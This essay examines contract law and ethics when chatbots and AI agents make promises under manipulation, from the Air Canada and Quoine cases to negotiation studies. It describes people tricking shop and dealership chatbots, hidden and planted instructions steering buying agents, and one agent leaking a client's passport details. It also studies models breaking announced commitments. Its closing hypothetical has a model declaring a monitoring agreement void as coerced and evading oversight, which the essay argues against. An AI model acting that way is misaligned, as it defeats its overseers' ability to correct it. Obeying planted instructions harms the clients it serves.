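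In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares he lists actually give damages of $670.88. He made two slips of ten dollars, both in the airline's favour.)

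The case has limited authority because, as Business Law Today notes, the tribunal is not a court. Rivers also decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on, so he did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract. But his reasoning shows why Bakke had a much weaker position than Moffatt, who had good reason to believe the chatbot. Bakke had written the chatbot's promise himself, so he knew where it came from.

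### A shop that gave things away

Many people who talk a program into a bargain are less innocent than Moffatt and less brazen than Bakke. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that the AI company set up in its San Francisco office in early 2025 with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with the customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. They talked it into handing out discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving some items away, including a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The model announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days.

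The second report on the shop, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers newer models with better tools and a second model acting as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, although the new chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Employees found other tricks. One claimed, without evidence, that a section of the company had voted to call the chief executive "Big Dawg", and the shopkeeping model ended up announcing that an employee named Mihir had won the job. Another employee proposed a contract that would fix the price of onions for January. Both models were ready to go ahead with 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound until a colleague told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

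If any of this had gone to court, the onion agreement would have been the easiest case, because a contract to do something illegal fails because of its content, however one side got the other to agree. The discounts would have been harder, since asking for a lower price is ordinary haggling and a shop that agrees to one normally has to honour it.

### Whose act it is

American law accepted contracts made by programs long before chatbots could negotiate. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under Minnesota's version (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Minnesota Statutes 325L.14*, 2025), two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing, and so can a program and a person. The act calls the program an "electronic agent", which is a little misleading because an agent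 in the usual legal sense is a person who acts for someone else. The act leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, so it does not settle whether a dealer must hand over a car for a dollar.

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the commission adopted in July 2024, deals more fully with whose act a program's action is. It is a text for states to adopt, and has no force in a country until that country enacts it. It works as follows:

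1. A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the program did.
2. If the parties have agreed on a way to attribute a program's actions, their agreement applies.
3. Otherwise, an action counts as the act of the person who uses the program for that purpose.
4. It still counts as that person's act if the result was unexpected.
5. Ordinary law decides what follows, including whether that person is liable.

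UNCITRAL's guide to the law explains that the user is the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant facts include who deployed the program, who controlled its settings and who benefited. At Watsonville the user was surely the dealer rather than Fullpath, though the dealer could still have made a claim against Fullpath for supplying a faulty product.

Under these rules, a company cannot disown its chatbot's agreements the way Rome disowned the peace made at the Caudine Forks, when it claimed that its consuls had no authority to make peace. The chatbot is not a separate person who could exceed their authority. Air Canada's argument failed for much the same reason.

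Some lawyers doubt that attribution extends this far. *Agentic commerce*, an article by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, asks whether an AI that sets terms by its own judgement still expresses its user's intention. It quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who thinks that vague instructions to a program do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise. But if vague instructions released the user from the agreement, businesses would benefit from instructing their programs badly, which would harm honest customers.

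In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a later experiment in which Claude models bought and sold for people, one model offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and explained that its user had allowed it to buy one thing for under $5. If it had offered $50 without mentioning the limit, the seller could not have known that anything was wrong. The user chose to have a program trade for them and could have capped its spending, so it seems fairer for the user to bear the loss.

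### When the other side knew

The Model Law includes an optional exception for unexpected actions. The other party cannot rely on what a program did if the business could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the business did not expect it.

Bakke's purchase meets both conditions. A dealer that installs a chatbot to answer shoppers' questions does not expect it to sell a new car for a dollar, and Bakke presumably knew this, because he dictated the chatbot's answers. Moffatt's case does not meet the second condition, because a refund within 90 days sounds like an ordinary airline policy.

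Requiring both conditions could give businesses less protection just when more people are cheating them. The better known a weakness becomes, the harder it is for a business to say that it could not have expected someone to exploit it. After the first phase of Project Vend, for example, Anthropic could hardly have been surprised when customers talked its model into discounts. A swindler might then argue that his trick was too common to count as unexpected.

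UNCITRAL's guide gives a partial answer by recording a view expressed during the drafting that an action is unexpected if the business would have made no contract, or only a fundamentally different one, had it known of the action from the start. A dealer may know that chatbots can be tricked and still be unwilling to sell a car for a dollar. The exception also leaves the ordinary law of mistake in place.

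Under that law, a customer may take advantage of some errors but not others. In the English case *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. The judges held that a seller who notices such an error may keep quiet unless he has promised old oats or deceived the buyer. By the same reasoning, a customer who notices that a shop has priced a tungsten cube below cost may buy it. But a customer cannot hold the shop to a price he knows it never meant to ask, for example when a clerk has written a price per pound instead of per piece.

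This distinction is hard to apply to a language model. The clerk had a different price in mind, but nobody at the dealership had considered whether to sell a Tahoe for a dollar, so a court has to decide whose thoughts to examine instead.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which arose from a breakdown rather than a trick. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but neglected to update the program that placed those orders, so the program stopped receiving outside prices and offers on the exchange dwindled. Six days later the exchange's software calculated that two customers who traded with borrowed funds might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

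That price came from a trading firm called B2C2, whose program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when it found too few other orders to work from. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for more than 3,000 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades rested on an obvious mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows it. If the other side merely ought to have known, the contract may be voidable, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening.

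The majority therefore examined the state of mind of the programmer, Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2. Both sides' programs were deterministic: the same input always produced the same output, so their actions could be traced to a person's decisions. The judges asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept such a price, and whether he had set out to profit from that. They would also have considered anything he or his colleagues learned before the trades. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 against unforeseen events, and held that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades.

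Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik criticised the trial judgment on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019), and the Court of Appeal quoted their complaint that it required a programmer to foresee, like Nostradamus, a mistake that had not yet happened. The majority replied that the programmer need only have the general kind of mistake in mind. That answer works well when someone has set a trap. A person who programs a buying agent to look for chatbots that are easily tricked and feed them instructions knows what kind of mistake he is exploiting, even if he isn't watching when it happens.

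Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen had in effect answered that question the next morning, when he emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since nobody suggested that this would harm an innocent third party. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He added that the same problem would arise if someone had hacked into Quoine's system, so his test would cover tricks as well as accidents.

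Part of the majority's reasoning could hurt a business whose chatbot has been tricked. The majority held that the two customers were not mistaken about the price, because the programs had produced it as their programmers intended. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, and that kind of mistake does not make a contract void. Bakke could say the same of the dealer, whose mistake was to assume that its chatbot would not accept silly offers.

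But nobody had programmed the chatbot to sell cars for a dollar, whereas Boonen had programmed B2C2's fallback price. Bakke also knew what he was doing at the time, so no court would need to reconstruct a programmer's thoughts. The majority itself accepted that a person cannot hold the other side to a term he knows it does not intend. This is the most likely reason Bakke was not entitled to a Tahoe.

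The majority's approach applies to deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose state of mind should count when such a system makes a contract with no person involved at the time. Courts have some experience with a similar problem in companies, which have no minds either. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020) quotes the UK Supreme Court as confident that judges who can find the "governing mind" of a corporation will be able to do the same for robots.

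The business that wrote the model's instructions, deployed it and could read its conversations seems a better party to bind than the developer of a general-purpose model, which knows nothing about a particular dealer's prices. UNCITRAL considered a similar rule, based on how a system was designed and put into operation, but left the matter to judges.

### Lies and hidden instructions

Fraser lied to the chatbot about who he was, whereas Bakke only gave it an order. A person who agrees to a contract because of a lie can normally cancel it, but it is unclear whom Fraser deceived. The chatbot could have replied before anyone at the dealership read his messages, and on UNCITRAL's view it has no mind that could be deceived.

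A lie to a company's program should count as a lie to the company. If the program's promises are the company's, it would be one-sided to ignore the lies that produced them. Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot told Moffatt. If Moffatt had invented the grandmother's death to get a cheaper fare, Air Canada should have been able to claim fraud, even if no employee had heard the story.

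A seller could also trick a buying agent without conversing with it, by putting hidden text on a web page that tells any program reading it to choose the most expensive model. This resembles Gilbert's case of Betty, who thinks she is only giving an autograph. The seller could not rely on such a purchase under UNCITRAL's exception, because he would know the buyer did not expect it.

The result changes if a stranger planted the text, for instance in a customer review, without the seller's knowledge. UNCITRAL's exception covers interference by third parties, but it still protects a seller who had no reason to suspect anything. The majority in Quoine reasoned similarly. If a third party's falsehood leads you to accept someone's offer, and that person neither knew of the falsehood nor took part in it, the contract stands. The buyer would have to pay the seller and try to recover the money from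 the stranger.

These disputes will often depend on records. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from the American arbitration body AAA-ICDR, introduces a paper by Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman and raises the question of what happens when nobody can explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority. Fullpath could read its chatbot's logs to see who had said what, but a shopper whose agent bought the wrong refrigerator might have no comparable record.

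Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing beforehand on who bears which risk. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for the European Law Institute to help them do this (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026). Such terms are of little use against a stranger who starts a chat with a company's AI.

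### Whether a program can be under duress

None of the Model Law's ten articles deals with duress, and nobody in these cases threatened anyone. Under the usual American test, a person is under duress if an improper threat leaves them no reasonable alternative. In law, a program has no property, body or liberty that a threat could endanger. The Minnesota statute is consistent with this view. It describes a person dealing with a program as "free to refuse" and does not mention whether the program is free. So only the operator can be under duress, but a threat can reach the operator in several ways.

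| What happens | Who is under pressure, in law | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A robber forces a manager to tell the program to accept a contract | The manager | Voidable for duress, as if the manager had signed by hand |
| An intruder takes control of the program and makes it accept | Nobody | Probably no contract, as when someone seizes your hand and makes it sign |
| A customer tells the program that he will burn down the company's warehouse unless it accepts his price | The company, though nobody there knows yet | Probably voidable for duress |
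| A customer tells the program that he will have it deleted unless it accepts his price | Nobody | Not duress, but the company can plead mistake |

The threat to the warehouse is the most doubtful case, because duress arguably protects people from having to choose out of fear, and nobody at the company was afraid or made a choice. But the law attributes the acceptance of the price to the company even though nobody there chose to accept it. If the program's answer counts as the company's, the company should be able to use the threat that produced it as a defense. Owens's injury account supports this, because the customer wronged the company by threatening its property, whoever or whatever read the message.

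The company would also have to show that the threat made a difference. This might be easier than with a human victim, because the company could rerun the program without the threat and see what price it accepts. If the program's answers vary, the company would need to do this many times.

A threat to delete the chatbot does not coerce the company, which could have ignored it. But a customer who has to threaten a chatbot to get his price presumably knows that the company would not have agreed to it, so the company can rely on the rules about mistake. Contract law does not cover the moral question of whether a program could have interests of its own that such a threat would violate.

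Lord Mance gives a slight hint of how a court might approach these cases, though he was dissenting in a case about mistake. He answered the suggestion that traders could protect themselves through their terms of business by saying that the same is true of many problems the law of mistake, misrepresentation and duress already covers. He said judges should adapt such principles to the age of algorithms.

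A voidable contract must be cancelled without much delay, which is a particular problem for automated sales because a second program may ship the goods before anyone has read the threat. Treating that shipment as the company's decision to keep the bargain would be unfair. But once an employee has read the conversation, the company should cancel promptly.

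## Whether an AI should keep a promise extracted from it

A court can treat a chatbot's promise as the company's without asking what the chatbot itself should do about it. Developers can't avoid that question, because a model often has to act on a promise, or refuse to, before any employee has read the conversation. Philosophers may never settle whether an AI can make a promise at all, or whether a threat would cancel it, but developers still have to choose how their models will behave.

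### Whether a model can promise

According to the philosopher John Searle, a promise presupposes that the speaker can do what he promises. Chatbots often fail this condition. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, describe one that answers "Sure, I'll remind you at 9 am" although nothing will make it run again at nine. They sent 293 requests of this kind to four fairly small models that anyone can download. When the models had no tools and no description of their own set-up, 45.9 per cent of their replies either promised something impossible or claimed that it was already done. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent, though it also graded the replies, including its own.

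This matters for extracted promises because many of them concern the future. If a chatbot keeps no memory between conversations, its promise to do something next week is worthless to the user, whether or not the user threatened it.

A sceptic will say that ability isn't enough. People who promise intend to do what they say, and others can hold them to it afterwards. Schelling's company gains the power to promise because its creditors can sue it, but a model has no money to lose. It is also unclear who would be making the promise, since thousands of copies of one model may be talking to different people at once and only one of them has said the words.

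The best argument on the other side is that people rely on what a model tells them. Scanlon bases the duty to keep a promise on the expectation the promisor creates, and a woman who plans her morning around a reminder is let down in the same way if it never comes, whether a person or a chatbot promised it. But this shows only that somebody ought to make sure the reminder arrives, and the obvious candidate is the company that provides the chatbot.

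Computer scientists use a less demanding idea of commitment, which doesn't depend on what a model intends. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), Wei, Shen and colleagues define a commitment as an action that a program owes to a particular person once some condition holds. Models plainly make commitments in this sense, and researchers can test whether the models keep them. Whether a model could also have a moral duty to keep its word is much less certain. If it can't, any such duty belongs to the people who run it.

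### What a threat would cancel

Wei and colleagues let only three kinds of people release a program from its promise: the person it owes, someone that person has named, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. They take this partly from Owens, who thinks a promise gives the promisee authority over the promisor. They do not discuss coercion, where their rule gives a strange result. A robber who extracts a promise is the person owed, so unless the operator's policy provides otherwise, only he or his delegate can cancel it.

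Owens denies that anyone can gain authority over a promisor by wronging him. This is hard to apply to a model, because a threat may not wrong it. But a threat or a lie usually wrongs the person or company behind the model, and that is enough to release them from the promise, whether or not the model itself can be wronged.

A model may also be unable to tell a real threat from a bluff, a story or a test, because it often has only text to go on, whereas Confucius could see the men at the gate. To apply a rule that forced promises are void, the model would have to know whether anyone had really forced it.

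### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how its models should behave, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. It makes exceptions where mistakes would have severe consequences, where a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". The last exception rests on the same argument Chwang makes about muggers, since people have a reason to pressure a model if they know that enough pressure will make it reconsider its position.

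Anthropic also asks its models to be more honest than most people are. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes its argument that people will need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more capable and influential. The standards he lists, which include being truthful, transparent and non-deceptive, affect whether a model should make a promise more than whether it should keep one. Confucius probably meant to break his oath when he swore it, and the rabbis of the Mishnah allowed a victim to vow falsely to a robber, but a model that follows these standards should not swear an oath it means to break.

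OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of them is promise-keeping as such. The Spec has a chain of command, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work. A stranger who negotiates with a user's agent is none of these, so his demands carry no authority of their own. The value of care still covers him, because it means attending to the circumstances of everyone affected.

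A promise extracted from a model can set these values against each other, since honesty may favour keeping it and harm minimization may favour breaking it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show a model what to do in difficult cases, such as this one. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so the document describes what OpenAI wants but does not reliably predict what a model will do.

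### Whether models keep the promises they make

Experiments give mixed results on whether models keep their commitments when nobody threatens them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six simple games. In one, diners agree to split the bill equally, and each then chooses a cheap dish or an expensive one. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4 per cent for a small Qwen model to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

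The result is less bad than it sounds, because the researchers prompted each model to maximise its payout and set no penalty for breaking an announcement. They also assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make them. In Shiffrin's terms, somebody else had scripted these promises, and she would not expect anyone to feel bound by them. The models were also more selective than the average suggests, taking 72.9 per cent of their chances to gain without hurting the group but only 38.4 per cent of their chances to gain at its expense.

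More worryingly, most of the models usually broke the announcement without mentioning in their reasoning that they were doing so. Zigong at least asked whether one may turn one's back on a covenant. A model that never notices a conflict between its promise and its action won't weigh the reasons for keeping its word.

In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let the models write their own announcements. Five players took part in each game for ten rounds. In every round a model first wrote a private plan, then made a public announcement, then acted. How often it kept its word depended heavily on the game:

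| Model | A game in which it broke few promises | A game in which it broke many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, when the lowest effort in the group set everyone's reward | 96.7%, when diners split the bill |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, in the same effort game | 61.9%, when one player had to bear a cost or all would lose |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when players shared a lake that overfishing would ruin | 98.6%, when a bar was pleasant only if fewer than half of them went |

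Sima Qian does not report what Confucius was thinking at the gate, but the private plans provide evidence of what the models intended. Where models broke their word most often, they had planned more than 90 per cent of the breaches while announcing something else. A written plan may not reflect what produced the model's choice, as the researchers point out, but it makes a sudden change of mind a less likely explanation.

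Some of these breaches did no harm. In the restaurant game, the Llama players announced they would order the expensive dish, but nearly all ordered the cheap one, which left everybody better off than if they had kept their word. Experience also changed some behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of that game and 6 per cent in the second, and later settled between 12 and 28 per cent. A single figure for a model's honesty would therefore be almost meaningless.

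Wei and colleagues studied promises in a more ordinary setting, an office chat in which an assistant has agreed to do something for an employee, such as book a room for Alice. They ran six models through 1,440 scripted episodes. In some, Alice cancels the request, and in others a colleague with no authority over it tells the assistant not to bother.

The smaller models tended to lose track of Alice's cancellation. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the task anyway in 69 per cent of such cases. Larger models kept track of it but followed orders from the wrong people. Qwen3.8-27B dropped the task 89 per cent of the time when a colleague directly told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 83 per cent of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol always dropped the task when the order came from Alice's manager.

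One paragraph of instructions about who may cancel a request largely stopped the larger models from dropping promises on the word of someone without authority. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of doing so, including in response to hints and messages from bots, fell from 28 to 1 per cent. This is encouraging, but the model was following a rule that somebody else had written. Without such a rule, it treated almost any direct request as permission to stop, so it could abandon a commitment without considering whether the promise had been coerced.

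### Pressure in negotiations

Programs that bargain for people face more deliberate pressure. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 downloadable models negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated client. Each situation had seven versions that differed in the other side's tactics. Liu counted how often the agent failed the client by accepting bad terms, acting without permission or revealing a secret.

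False deadlines raised the rate of such failures by one percentage point and invented legal limits did not raise it, so neither had a clear effect. Instructions planted in the other side's messages raised it by 16 points. In one case, Gemma-4-12B gave out the client's passport number and home address in response to a request disguised as an automated compliance check.

Li and Shi (2026) tested how 13 models handled ultimatums, false urgency and repeated demands in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* Nine harmed the client in fewer than a fifth of cases. Three did so in more than half, mainly because they also refused reasonable requests from the client. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate by phone, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The totals combine giving in, leaking secrets and refusing too much, so they don't show how often persistence alone changed a deal.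 But they show that an agent can't protect its client just by becoming suspicious of everyone.

Anger seems to be a risky bargaining tactic. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), sellers lowered their prices much faster for angry buyer programs than for happy ones, but the angry buyers almost never closed a deal. Programs can also learn to apply pressure without anyone teaching them a particular threat. In *EvoEmo* (2025), seller programs that researchers optimised for profit started warning buyers that the price would rise unless they committed within five rounds.

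By Wertheimer's test, most of this is hard bargaining. A seller may raise his price and a buyer may walk away, because neither owes the other a deal. The exception is lying about the condition of the goods, which the *EvoEmo* sellers also did. But none of Liu's tactics involves a threat to injure anyone or damage anything, and in Li and Shi's example of an ultimatum, the buyer only threatens to leave. These results are therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to real duress.

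### A user makes a model swear

Suppose a user gets a chatbot to swear to carry out his next request, whatever it is. He then asks for help breaking into his former wife's email, and when the chatbot refuses, he accuses it of lying.

The chatbot should refuse, because a promise to do serious wrong is void by virtue of what it requires, like an officer's promise to kill his ruler. If it instead answered, as Confucius did to Zigong, that the oath was forced, it would imply that a freely sworn oath would have bound it to help with the break-in. The chatbot also could not give what the user asked for, since its developer had already ruled out such help. Even Hobbes, who thought that forced promises bind, held that an earlier covenant voids a later one that conflicts with it.

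The user does have a fair complaint about the oath. A chatbot that swears to do whatever he asks has said something false. It could have avoided this by changing the words of the oath, as Yan Ying did in the temple at Qi, and promising to help with anything it properly could. Once it has sworn, the honest course is to admit that it should not have promised and to tell him that it won't do what he asks.

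Users can also invent an oath by pasting in a fake earlier conversation in which the model swore obedience, and a model without memory can't check it. The players in Shi and colleagues' one-shot games were in a similar position, because the prompt attributed to them announcements they had never made. Developers should therefore not want a model to treat a record of a promise as proof that it made one, especially when the person who supplies the record benefits from it.

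Some promises to users deserve more respect. A man who is trying to stop gambling might make a chatbot promise not to help him place bets, even if he begs. Under Wei and colleagues' rule, he can release the chatbot from the promise whenever he likes, because it was made to him. But he asked for the promise to protect himself against the moment when he begs. Here the pressure comes after the promise and is meant to break it, and the chatbot would serve him better by reminding him of what he asked for before it considers setting the promise aside.

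### A stranger threatens a purchasing agent

An AI agent is buying a used car for a woman and has given the seller her home address for delivery. The seller threatens to publish the address unless the agent accepts a price $3,000 higher than the one they agreed on.

The threat is wrongful, so the client would probably not be bound if her agent gave in. But the agent should not agree, because it has no authority to spend her money this way. Unlike Confucius, who was held captive and had to weigh his disciples' lives against the oath, the agent can stop replying and tell her what has happened. So it has no need to say yes and then back out, which Anthropic's honesty standards would forbid anyway.

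However, the agent should not just ignore the threat, since the danger to the client is real. She may want to call the police or decide that paying is worth it, and a rule that the agent must never yield should not take that choice from her.

Firmness matters more for programs than for people because threats to programs can be very cheap. The gang in the earlier example needed its victims to pay more than a third of the time to profit. Suppose an automated threat costs one cent to send and earns $50 whenever an agent gives in. If the agent gives in with probability p, the sender's average profit in dollars is 50p − 0.01, which is positive when p is above 0.0002, or one time in 5,000.

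In Liu's tests, even the most resistant model followed planted instructions about 5 per cent of the time. If threats worked that often, each message would earn its sender about $2.49. A developer therefore needs some control outside the model, even if the model nearly always resists. Liu tried code that checks for the client's permission before any binding step. On the one model tested, it stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not stop the model from giving away secrets.

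If the agent has already agreed to pay, it should tell the client at once rather than quietly withhold the money. The deal would normally be voidable, so she could keep it if she wanted the car at the higher price. An agent that decides on its own that the deal is void takes that choice away from her.

### A developer sets conditions

In the third case, the pressure comes from the model's developer. Suppose the developer tells the model that it must accept monitoring of all its work or be retrained. The model objects, then writes that it accepts. Some weeks later, it comes across a task on which the monitoring has failed. It reasons that it agreed only because of the threat of retraining, that a forced covenant does not count, and that it may now do as it likes.

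Confucius reasoned at Pu that a coerced oath is not binding, and this reasoning is dangerous when applied to an AI. A developer can always retrain its model, so the model makes every agreement under that power. If this made the agreements void, no commitment to a developer would ever bind a model, and the model could use that argument whenever it was convenient, much as Confucius explained himself only once he was safely on the road to Wei.

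Even a model that tried to judge fairly would make many mistakes. Suppose that one in every 1,000 demands its overseers make is really wrongful, and that the model classifies 95 per cent of demands correctly, whether they are wrongful or not. These figures are invented, but they show the problem:

1. Out of 100,000 demands, 100 are wrongful and 99,900 are legitimate.
2. The model correctly identifies 95 of the wrongful ones.
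3. It also mistakes 5 per cent of the legitimate ones, or 4,995, for coercion.
4. It therefore rejects 5,090 demands, and fewer than 2 per cent of these were wrongful.

How much this matters depends on how the model acts on its judgment. If it complains openly in all 5,090 cases, people can read the complaints, and the 95 justified ones may do some good. If it secretly treats its commitments as void, it escapes legitimate oversight in 4,995 of them.

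Anthropic and OpenAI both try to rule out the secret course. Anthropic's first priority for Claude is that it not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, including decisions to retrain it or shut it down. KIberblick reports that in the new Model Spec, OpenAI wants its models to stay open to correction and not evade monitoring or shutdown. OpenAI also prefers a chain of command to models that choose which instructions to obey. It says that if it trained models to choose according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

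Defenders of these policies can argue that lawful authority is not duress. Muniu's oath bound him because a judge was entitled to demand it, and a developer is likewise entitled to monitor and retrain its own software. Under Wertheimer's test, a developer that insists on monitoring a model does not coerce it if the model has no right to be free of monitoring.

A better reply appeals to a duty that exists without the promise. Chwang's Johnny ought to apologise for trampling the sandcastle whether or not his mother forced him to promise. If a model ought not to deceive the people responsible for it, that duty holds whether or not it ever agreed, and showing that the agreement was forced would not make the deception permissible. This reply works even if the model in the example is right about the threat.

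Neither reply removes the need for judgment, because Anthropic's rule protects only legitimate oversight. A thief who copies a model and gives it orders has no claim to its obedience. But the question of who is giving the order, and whether they have the authority to, is narrower than the question of whether the pressure was fair. GPT-6.1 Sol answered a question of this narrower kind well once it had a written rule.

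People who take the welfare of AI systems seriously can object that the comparison with a court is too generous to developers. Muniu's judge was not his opponent in the lawsuit, whereas a developer writes the conditions, profits from the work, and decides what to do about complaints. If a model has interests that matter morally, owning the software does not by itself entitle the developer to treat the model however it likes, and Wertheimer's test can't be applied until someone has settled what the model is entitled to. Unlike the captors at Pu, a developer can also train the other party to agree sincerely, so a model's sincere agreement is poor evidence that the conditions are fair.

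There is also a practical objection, which is that a developer may one day want to make a deal with a model, such as offering it something in return for admitting misbehavior. The offer works only if the model has reason to believe it, so the developer must be able to bind itself, like Schelling's company. A developer that has extracted agreement by threats has given the model little reason to trust its offers.

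Mowshowitz's *Claude's Constitutional Structure* quotes a reader who was struck by Anthropic's promise to try to fulfil its obligations to Claude, and who thought the constitution read like a negotiation with a separate party. Mowshowitz thinks the reader is mistaken in several ways, but in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* he suggests a modest commitment of this sort, under which Anthropic would at least ask the latest version of Claude Opus about any change to the constitution and say so publicly if it overrode the answer.

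These are good reasons for developers to accept duties towards their models, and perhaps to let someone outside the company hear complaints, but they are much weaker reasons for letting a model release itself from a promise. A model that believes its developer has treated it badly may be wrong, and people who can't see its reasoning have no way to correct the error. Hudhayfa had a better excuse for breaking his oath to the Quraysh than Confucius had for breaking his at Pu, yet he took the question to Muhammad instead of deciding it himself.

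The comparison with parole also implies that a developer should ask for a promise only when the model is free to refuse. A prisoner's parole deserved trust partly because he could refuse to give it and stay in captivity. If a model can openly decline a condition without being punished, its agreement carries some information. A developer that will impose the condition whatever the model answers would do better to call it a rule.
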